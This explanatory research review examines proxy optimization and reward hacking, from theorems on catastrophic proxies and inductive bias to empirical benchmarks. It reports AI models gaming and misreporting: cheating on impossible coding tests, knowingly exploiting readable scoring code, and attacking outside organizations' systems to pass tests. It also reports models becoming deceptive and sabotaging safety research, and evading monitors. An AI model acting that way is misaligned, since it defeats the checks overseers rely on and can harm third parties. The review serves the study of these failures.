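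Gui and colleagues' simulations show the same thing for heavy tails. The parameter ν of a t-distribution sets how heavy its tail is, and the gain from selecting among n draws eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/ν). In their main simulations, true value began to fall within 512 draws whenever ν was between 2.5 and 6. With ν = 30, it was still rising at 512 draws, and halving the gain at the n^(−1/30) rate would take about a billion times as many draws.

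Testing can't settle which case a developer faces, because a flaw confined to a small enough part of the ranking barely changes the measured curve. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses in the test. If a proxy still works well at 1,000 draws, it has no serious flaw in roughly the top thousandth of its ranking as a whole. The top millionth, where a search with a million draws would find most of its winners, remains untested.

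## Whether inductive bias keeps learners away from exploits

We can model inductive bias as the probability of each policy or outcome before optimization begins. A learner might then never reach an exploit that starts out very improbable, even if it has the highest score. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly optimization makes improbable outcomes likely, and on whether exploits start out improbable.

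### One wrong state is enough

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues define an optimizer very broadly. It has a starting probability distribution that gives every world state some chance of occurring, a target that assigns each state a value, and an optimizing power k. When k = 0, the distribution doesn't change. As k grows, the average target value never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose target values are arbitrarily close to the highest.

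They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it drives average true value down to its minimum as k grows without limit. This must happen for every optimizer that fits the definition and every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability.

Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People value the four outcomes at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. Suppose training produces a proxy with the same values except that it gives the crash 1.0. The proxy is correct for three of the four outcomes, but it is catastrophic because it ranks the crash highest.

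Theorem 4.1 generalizes this to any finite world, with values between 0 and 1. If people value some states more than others and rate none of them 1, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it scores only one state wrong. The proof constructs such a proxy by giving the worst state a score of 1. A junction with 20 switches has about a million configurations, so even a proxy that scores 99.9999 percent of them correctly could be catastrophic.

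Theorem 4.2 shows that if a world has perfect states and people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. For example, if people rated "both straight" at 1, raising the crash to 1 would only create a tie, and some optimizers would still send both trains straight. The proxy would also have to lower the score of "both straight", so it would be wrong about two of the four states.

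Both theorems are about unlimited optimization power, so the starting distribution doesn't affect their conclusions. They don't establish how quickly the harm occurs. The definition covers both an optimizer that jumps to the top-scoring state at any power above zero and one that takes far longer than any real training run to reach it.

### How long a low starting probability delays the crash

The Boltzmann optimizer shows how the starting distribution affects speed. As with the KL penalty in Goldilocks' Law, the probability of each state x is proportional to

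p(x) · exp(k · g(x)),

where p(x) is the starting probability and g(x) is the proxy score. In the railway example, the crash becomes more likely than the best state when

k > ln(p_best / p_crash) / 0.1,

where 0.1 is the difference between their proxy scores. The table assumes that the other three states share the remaining starting probability equally. For comparison, it also gives the number of draws at which best-of-n sampling returns the crash half the time.

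| Starting probability of the crash | Power at which the crash overtakes the best state | Draws for a 50% chance of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | Any above 0 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 35 | 69 |
| 1 in a million | 127 | 690,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 265 | 690 billion |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Making the crash a million times rarer only about doubles the power needed, from 127 to 265, because that power grows with the logarithm of the rarity. Optimization works well before that point. When the crash starts with a probability of one in a million, average true value rises from 0.67 to almost 0.90 at a power of 40. It is still 0.84 at 100, but falls to 0.08 at 150.

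With best-of-n sampling, however, a crash that is a million times rarer takes a million times as many draws to find. Policy-gradient training is also very slow to make a rare exploit common, as in the earlier two-response example. Low starting probabilities therefore protect well against optimizers that have to find an exploit by chance, but poorly against any process that can directly raise the probability of high-scoring states.

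Only a probability of exactly zero prevents the crash at every power. A hard restriction, such as a mechanical lock that stops both switches from turning at once, can make the probability zero, but a preference for some solutions over others cannot.

The result also depends on the gap in proxy score. If the crash scored only 0.91, the power needed would be ten times as high. If it tied with the best state at 0.9, optimization would never change their relative probabilities, so a crash that started out a million times less likely would stay that way. Inductive bias can therefore permanently decide between an exploit and an honest solution that score equally well, but it can only delay an exploit that scores higher.

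### A bad proxy that exists and one that training is likely to produce

The theorems also don't show how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the most natural proxies to be good when the training condition is strict. They prove that in a continuous world a catastrophic proxy exists however small the permitted error, but the one they construct has an artificial-looking spike at the worst state.

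Suppose training mis-scores one of the four railway states, each equally likely, by giving it a random score between 0 and 1. The crash gets the highest score only if the error falls on the crash and the random score exceeds 0.9. The probability of this is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 percent, so training would rarely produce the catastrophic proxy even though it exists.

That figure depends entirely on the assumption that errors are spread evenly. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming instead that simpler proxies are more likely, since trained models tend to learn simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make any given function's probability as large or small as we like. The assumption is useful only if we know which measure of simplicity matches the functions real networks tend to learn.

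### What networks favour before training

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared gradient descent with random guessing. They trained networks on 10,000 images to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits, then recorded how each network labelled 100 new images. All of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings of those new images are compatible with a perfect training score, but a few tens of them accounted for 90 percent of the trained networks.

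They then estimated how often each labelling would arise if they drew the weights at random and kept only networks that fit the training data. Almost the same few labellings dominated as with gradient descent, and the average error was 1.6 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for gradient descent. Most of the preference for good solutions therefore seems to be built into the network before training starts. The estimate relies on an approximation for very wide networks.

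Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, explain why networks can learn simple solutions even though complex ones are far more numerous. They studied networks that give a yes-or-no answer for each of 128 inputs. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, but the probability that random weights produce any particular function of that complexity shrinks at about the same rate. The two effects roughly cancel, so complex functions don't dominate.

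The researchers could weaken this bias by starting from larger random weights. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse on new inputs when the correct function was simple. A learner that chose uniformly at random from all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Gradient descent also finds networks that generalize better than typical networks that fit the same data, at least when data are scarce. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated the accuracy of typical random networks that fit the training set perfectly. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, their basic network reached 28.5 percent accuracy on new images when its weights were drawn at random from those that fit the training set, and 58.7 percent when it was trained with gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. The gap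 generally shrank with more data across three architectures and two datasets, although these were small networks whose weights could take only two values.

All three papers compare solutions that fit the training data perfectly and so score equally. They are good evidence that inductive bias can exclude an enormous number of bad solutions when a good one scores just as well, but they don't show that it can keep a learner away from an exploit that scores higher.

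### When the simplest solution is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity helps only if the honest solution is simpler than the exploit. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule that minimizes

(bits needed to describe the rule) + N · (extra bits per example caused by its errors),

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and its errors cost 0.3 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and makes no errors. The learner prefers the shortcut until it has seen 3,000 examples. If the shortcut fails so rarely that its errors cost only 0.001 bits per example, the switch takes 900,000 examples. If it never fails in training, the switch never comes.

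More data can also lead a learner away from the intended rule. A complicated cue that works only in the training environment may predict slightly better than that rule, and with enough data the learner will adopt it. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and the networks switched features in the order it predicted.

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, seem to have a similar bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, and that large pretrained models often use shortcuts on simple reasoning tasks.

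In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can take the form of a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In its best-known example, a CoinRun agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. A third was rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

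Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which the model Gopher had to evaluate expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. It asked questions even when all the values were known.

The reward in Langosco and colleagues' experiments was correct, so the agents weren't exploiting a flaw in it. Their inductive bias led them to pursue a goal that merely accompanied the reward in training. A bias that keeps a learner away from flaws in one proxy can therefore introduce another proxy, which a capable agent might then optimize.

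Limited optimization can make this more likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse whose cheese is nearly always in the corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of training mazes, and total reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may produce this mouse. It could then fail almost every time once the cheese is usually elsewhere. A perfect optimizer would avoid the problem if every maze it later meets had some chance of appearing in training.

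Their theorem shows that this failure is possible, but it doesn't model which policy the learner's bias favours. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly proves that a learner may learn the wrong goal in an environment where two goals look alike. In practice, a few informative examples can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it.

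Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where its reward falls furthest below the best possible. They prove that an agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralization but didn't always prevent it. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, where a proxy is most likely to be wrong.

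### Whether the number of bad solutions matters

Some people expect training to go wrong because bad solutions greatly outnumber good ones. For example, Maier and colleagues note that far more predictors fit a finite dataset than are optimal on real data, and conclude that some misgeneralization will persist as models and datasets grow.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly criticize an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because many different goals could motivate one.

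They reply that the same logic would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Networks trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples do generalize, even though there are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and nearly every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers for most of the other pairs. They generalize despite being able to represent bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data perfectly and fail on new data. These bad networks lay close to the good one that ordinary training found, which was 98.5 percent accurate.

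Critics answered that the addition example should count settings of a network's weights. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complex ones. Suppose a network has 20 bits of memory. A rule that uses 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce it, while a rule that uses 18 bits has four. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules, and Steven Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Counting settings also correctly predicts that networks generalize.

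This reply preserves the counting argument only by replacing the count with a weighted sum, and the result then depends mostly on the weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) shows that such weights are partly measurable. It estimates how likely random initialization is to produce a network that behaves almost exactly like a particular trained one. Comparing exploits with honest solutions would require the total for all networks that share each behaviour, which is much harder to estimate.

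*counting arguments in ai safety*, an essay from May 2026, uses a geometrical puzzle to explain why the choice of what to count matters. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

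One commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable choice. The essay's author answered that most possible genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse might produce something without legs, but natural selection produces legs easily. This analogy is a good reason not to infer the result of a selection process from the number of options, but it doesn't give us reason to expect a good result, because selection for a flawed score can also produce exploits easily.

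The fact that networks generalize to ordinary tests is strong evidence against solutions that fail often, but almost no evidence against rare exploits. A solution that is wrong half the time will almost certainly make a mistake within 100 independent training examples, but one that misbehaves in one case in a million has a 99 percent chance of getting through 10,000 examples without a mistake.

Byrnes adds that a sufficiently capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so training data could not distinguish between goals. He accepts that the CoinRun agents are far from capable of this and doubts that it describes current language models well.

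Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Rejecting one argument for scheming doesn't justify a figure that low, and their estimate also depends on claims about inductive bias. One of these claims is that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little as inputs change, while a schemer must react sharply to subtle cues. But modern models can react sharply to small cues, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's tentative experiment when the prompt began with one extra sentence.

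### What pretraining on human text changes

Language models learn to predict human text before reinforcement learning begins, so they start with different probabilities of producing honest solutions and exploits than a model with random weights would.

Suppose an honest solution and an exploit are each ten words long, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. A model that chose words at random would produce each one about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Now suppose pretraining raises the probability of the honest solution to one in ten and that of the exploit to one in 10,000. Pretraining has then made the exploit a thousand times less likely than the honest solution, but it has also cut the number of attempts needed to find the exploit from about 10⁴⁷ to about 10,000.

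The real numbers depend on the task. Human text contains much honest work, but also descriptions of cheating, security flaws and ways to please an examiner. One commenter on the 2026 essay guessed that a superintelligent network with random weights would have almost no chance of being friendly, compared with perhaps 20 percent for one built on a pretrained model. He offered the numbers only as illustrations, but his view shows that someone can accept a counting argument and still think the details of training matter far more.

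Pretraining can also give a model habits unrelated to the reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

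Belrose and Pope illustrate how a pretrained model's learned tendencies interact with strong selection. A hospital system asks a language model for N plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the one with the lowest risk. They argue that even an enormous N would not lead to a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the scoring model learned from ordinary medical plans and would not give blackmail an extreme score. It would more likely favour a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

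That is a reasonable argument against one kind of dangerous behaviour, but the plan they expect is still an exploit, because it gets an excellent score while leaving the patient untreated. Pretraining makes such plans rare among the first few proposals, but one will still turn up if N is large enough.

A KL penalty can preserve the influence of pretraining. Belrose and Pope compare it to Bayesian reasoning, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The strength of the penalty sets k in the Boltzmann formula. If the probability of the railway crash starts at one in a million and the penalty holds k at 50, the probability is about 0.04 percent however long training continues. If a weaker penalty lets k reach 150, the probability is 91 percent.

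## Evidence from trained networks as they grow stronger

Experiments on trained networks give mixed support to the claim, in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that "reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". To test this claim, researchers have to keep the proxy fixed while the learner becomes stronger, and few studies do this cleanly.

Developers can strengthen a system by optimizing the same network harder (with more training steps, draws or attempts) or by switching to a more capable network. If better systems approach a perfect optimizer, exploitation should increase either way.

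Researchers also keep the proxy fixed in different ways. Some train every network on the same reward. Others give the same test to finished models that developers trained on different rewards. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model earns no reward for its score in such a test, so any cheating is evidence of what it learned in training.

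### Nine flawed proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling road traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured the true reward.

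As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

| Flaw in the proxy | Number of proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different goals standing in for the right ones | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measures only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Proxies that gave attributes the wrong weights did the least damage. This fits Neth's point that theorems about omitted attributes don't cover wrong weights, but nine proxies are too few to establish a pattern.

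In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. If one stops and the other 19 speed up to 22, the average speed rises to 20.9, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

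The correlation between proxy and true reward was positive in most of the tasks, even for fully trained networks that were exploiting the proxy, so it was a poor warning sign of exploitation.

Larger networks did no harm with the other four proxies. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also earned them more points, and points were the true objective. A few agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane safe at the start of the level.

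One of the five failures, in the insulin task, is debatable because many patients would prefer the larger network's treatment even if it cost more. The proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was low cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra insulin costs more than it saves if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 units.

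Pan and colleagues also strengthened agents without making them larger. When they trained an agent for longer on a Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth flying, true reward rose and then fell. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same. Giving the epidemic agent more test results had a similar but smaller effect. In these last two cases, true reward fell even though the agents got no closer to the proxy's maximum, so approaching that maximum can't have caused the drop.

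### A reward model in place of people

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then optimized a language model against one of these proxies and used the gold model to measure true quality.

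Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 6 nats, or about 1,100 draws, the gold score would return to its starting level only after about 72 billion draws. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

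Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the decline is smooth over this range. They warn that the formulas may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. More training data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies barely did better than chance. Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes.

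### Larger networks trained on the same reward

In a small part of the same study, Gao and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to bounded learners. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy gave better responses from the start and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to overoptimize sooner, but both policies reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

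One explanation they suggest is that, if this training works like Bayesian reasoning, a larger network provides a better prior but doesn't optimize any harder. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

Later studies found that weaker models sometimes exploit a reward more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as response length. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of several sizes to answer questions about images. Larger models exploited the same reward less, but at 32 billion parameters the rate was still 11.9 percent with the better of two reward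 designs, and the poorer design still favoured worse answers on average.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite among small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited a flawed evaluator only 8 percent of the time and scored 0.10 on a measure of how well it understood what the evaluator would accept. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.82 on that measure and often exploited the evaluator. But the model with the highest score, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did so 48 percent of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models of its size. Understanding the evaluator seems to make a model able to exploit it, but the model won't necessarily do so.

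The networks' starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the proxy without first teaching them what people wanted. Language models have already learned something about how to do the task as intended from pretraining, and larger models have usually learned more.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, either by altering one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. It told models to follow the written instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong. A program could therefore pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measured how often models cheated.

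The benchmark includes 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 shorter programming puzzles. When one expected answer was wrong, GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76 percent of the repairs but only 2.9 percent of the puzzles. When two tests conflicted, it cheated on 54 percent of the repairs. Stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

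GPT-5's cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the puzzles with conflicting tests, it fell from 92 percent with a loose prompt to 1 percent with the strictest one. On the repairs, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54 to 9 percent. The model and the tests stayed the same, so neither ability nor the proxy can explain these changes. An agent that cared only about passing the tests would have ignored both the stricter wording and the chance to stop.

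Anthropic uses impossible tasks in its own evaluations. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these cheating rates:

| Impossible task | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Warning against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | No warning against cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
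| Using a computer | Warning against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its most capable model at the time, cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every condition. It also responded more to the warning. On the computer tasks, the warning slightly raised Opus 4.6's cheating rate. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the April rates may not apply to them. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 also took fewer shortcuts than its predecessor.

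### Tests that an honest program could pass

Most real tasks have an honest solution. METR ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two collections of software and research tasks. The model tried to exploit the scoring in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection and about 30 percent on the other. On one task, every run eventually included such an attempt.

METR suggests that the difference could be due to the model being able to read the entire scoring code in the second collection. It adds that those tasks may also have been harder. Zhong and colleagues' results support the first explanation. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, although honest performance on the original tasks fell too.

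METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its exploits matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned an exploit in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and in 70 to 95 percent with four other prompts. Each prompt had only 20 runs, so a difference of 10 percentage points is two runs.

Human experts could earn more by scoring higher on METR's tasks, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. Competence and an incentive are evidently not enough to produce exploitation. The comparison is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

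*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents on 30 programming projects, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank as ability increased.

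This is a good example of solutions that score equally well on a proxy but differ greatly in quality. But the gap is an imperfect measure of exploitation, because it counts both a program that memorizes the visible answers, which one agent wrote, and a genuine attempt whose features don't fit together because the model couldn't do better. Some of the improvement in stronger models may therefore come from greater skill rather than a weaker tendency to exploit tests.

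Larger programs had larger gaps. The cutoff for the worst tenth of gaps rose about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. As agents took more search steps, the typical gap never disappeared, and the most severe gaps often grew.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews more recent evidence and finds mixed results on whether stronger models exploit tests more often. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The software company Cursor found that stronger models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, except among Claude models. Since the exception changes from one test to another, the details of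 training and testing probably matter at least as much as general ability.

Rogero is more confident that exploits have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of several outside organizations, apparently to cheat on tests. Earlier models could not have carried out exploits that need many steps, so individual cases can become more serious even while the cheating rate falls.

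### What else changes as models improve

Developers usually improve a model's rewards along with the model, which can make a stronger model look safer than it would be with the old rewards. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the reward model during training, so that k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, raises the final gold score by β·d·log k. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single reward model, using three in turn would slightly more than double the gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up.

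Larger reward models aren't always better. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of good and exploitative responses. Each model preferred the good response 68 to 84 percent of the time on average, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. Gao and colleagues found a clear benefit from size because they trained all their reward models the same way.

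Fixing known flaws may also leave others for a capable model to find. According to Rogero, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that models in training had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months. After OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, the models found another way to misuse the system within days.

Developers also train models not to cheat, which can lower the measured rate of cheating without removing the tendency. METR warns that penalizing the exploits a monitor catches may teach a model to use ones the monitor misses. Rogero describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit rewards in production training also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

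In the same study, telling the model during training that exploits were allowed reduced the spread of bad behaviour. The score an exploit earns therefore doesn't determine what a model learns from it. This supports the view that real learners differ in kind from perfect optimizers. However, researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and later work has found gaps in it.

When Zhong and colleagues asked AI monitors to find cheating in transcripts of the impossible repairs, the monitors caught only 42 to 65 percent of it. Concealment in the transcripts doesn't affect the measured cheating rates, because every pass on an impossible repair counts as cheating. But a model that reasons about its grader might still lower its rate by recognizing the test and behaving well only there.

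Counting only successful exploits creates a bias in the other direction. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score in *ImpossibleBench* as one that never tries. Part of the higher rate among stronger models could therefore come from greater skill at cheating rather than a greater inclination to cheat.

Task difficulty matters too, since people tend to give stronger models harder work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles with built-in opportunities to cheat, each at five levels of difficulty. Most models cheated more as the puzzles became harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of *easier* tasks. These results are compatible because making a puzzle harder reduces the chance of winning honestly, while in *ImpossibleBench* that chance is always zero, and a more complex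 project can also make cheating harder.

### Harder optimization and more capable learners

The studies suggest that optimizing the same learner harder increases exploitation more reliably than switching to a more capable one. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the repairs with conflicting tests from 33 to 38 percent. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and the safety research organization Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as its training progressed. When different models are compared, the stronger ones sometimes exploit more and sometimes less.

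| Finding | Better fit |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: gold score rises and then smoothly falls with more optimization | Gradual approach to the limit |
| Zhao and colleagues: severe gaps often grow with more search | Gradual approach to the limit |
| Pan and colleagues: true reward falls for five of nine proxies as networks grow | Both, because the direction fits the limit argument but the result depends on the proxy |
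| Pan and colleagues: finer control lowers true reward while the proxy score stays level | Difference in kind |
| Gao and colleagues: a policy five times larger overoptimizes no sooner | Difference in kind |
| Zhong and colleagues: stronger models usually cheat more, but newer Claude models cheat less | Both |
| Zhong and colleagues: a stricter prompt nearly eliminates GPT-5's cheating on puzzles | Difference in kind |
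| Zhao and colleagues: stronger models do better on hidden tests with similar visible scores | Difference in kind |
| METR: o3 knowingly exploits scoring code that it can read | Both, because METR did not measure how the rate changes with ability |

The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues observed are hard to predict from either view. A smooth approach to the maximum gives no reason to expect a sharp change at one network size, and the drops occurred in learners that were otherwise improving. They make more sense if we ask which policies a learner can reach. A small traffic network merges its cars because training hasn't found a better policy, while training a larger one finds that stopping the cars scores higher. A developer couldn't predict that change from the true rewards of the smaller networks, because those don't show how large a network must be before training finds the exploit.

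## Evidence from evolution and selective breeding

Natural selection is a far less efficient search than training a modern network, but it has had billions of years. Biologists have long argued about how close it gets to the best possible result. Breeders use the same process with a score they choose, which makes it easier to see what happens to the traits that score leaves out.

### Natural selection as a bounded optimizer

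Selection can favour only variants that already exist in a population. New variants arise mostly through small random changes, and chance eliminates even most of the useful ones. In a large population, a new mutation that raises the expected number of surviving offspring by 1 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading.

Selection also lacks foresight, so a change that reduces fitness (expected reproductive success) now will usually disappear, even if it would have made a much better design possible later. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of feathers, which probably first evolved in dinosaurs to regulate temperature and only later helped birds to fly.

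Inheritance can prevent selection from reaching the best result. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.8 with none and 0 with two. Average fitness would be highest if everyone had one copy, but on average only half the children of two such parents do. Selection therefore settles where about 28 percent of people have one copy and average fitness is 0.83.

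### The dispute over optimality models

Many biologists nevertheless predict traits by working out which option would be best. *Optimality models in behavioural biology* (McNamara, Houston and Collins) describes how such models compare actions, such as feeding and hiding, by their effect on future reproduction.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this approach in a 1979 paper on "spandrels", the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome on arches has these spaces, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists made the same mistake when they invented a purpose for every trait and replaced each failed explanation with another. Some traits are by-products, accidents or results of how bodies develop. Maynard Smith, who used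 optimality models himself, reviewed Lewontin's criticisms in 1978 and thought the most damaging was that such explanations are hard to test.

Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, defended the use of optimality models. A modeller specifies the available options, what counts as success and how each option affects it. They argued that if the prediction fails, at least one of those assumptions is wrong, so the modeller is testing the assumptions rather than whether nature optimizes. This is a good defence if the modeller makes precise predictions, but a modeller who keeps revising the assumptions can eventually fit almost any trait.

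Modellers also usually ignore genetics. They assume that a trait will evolve as if each strategy passed directly from parent to offspring, which Alan Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit" in 1984. According to Orzack and Sober's *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* (1994), the reasoning is that selection will overcome genetic and developmental constraints if a trait matters enough. The assumption fails for sickle-cell disease because the fittest type doesn't reliably produce offspring of its own type.

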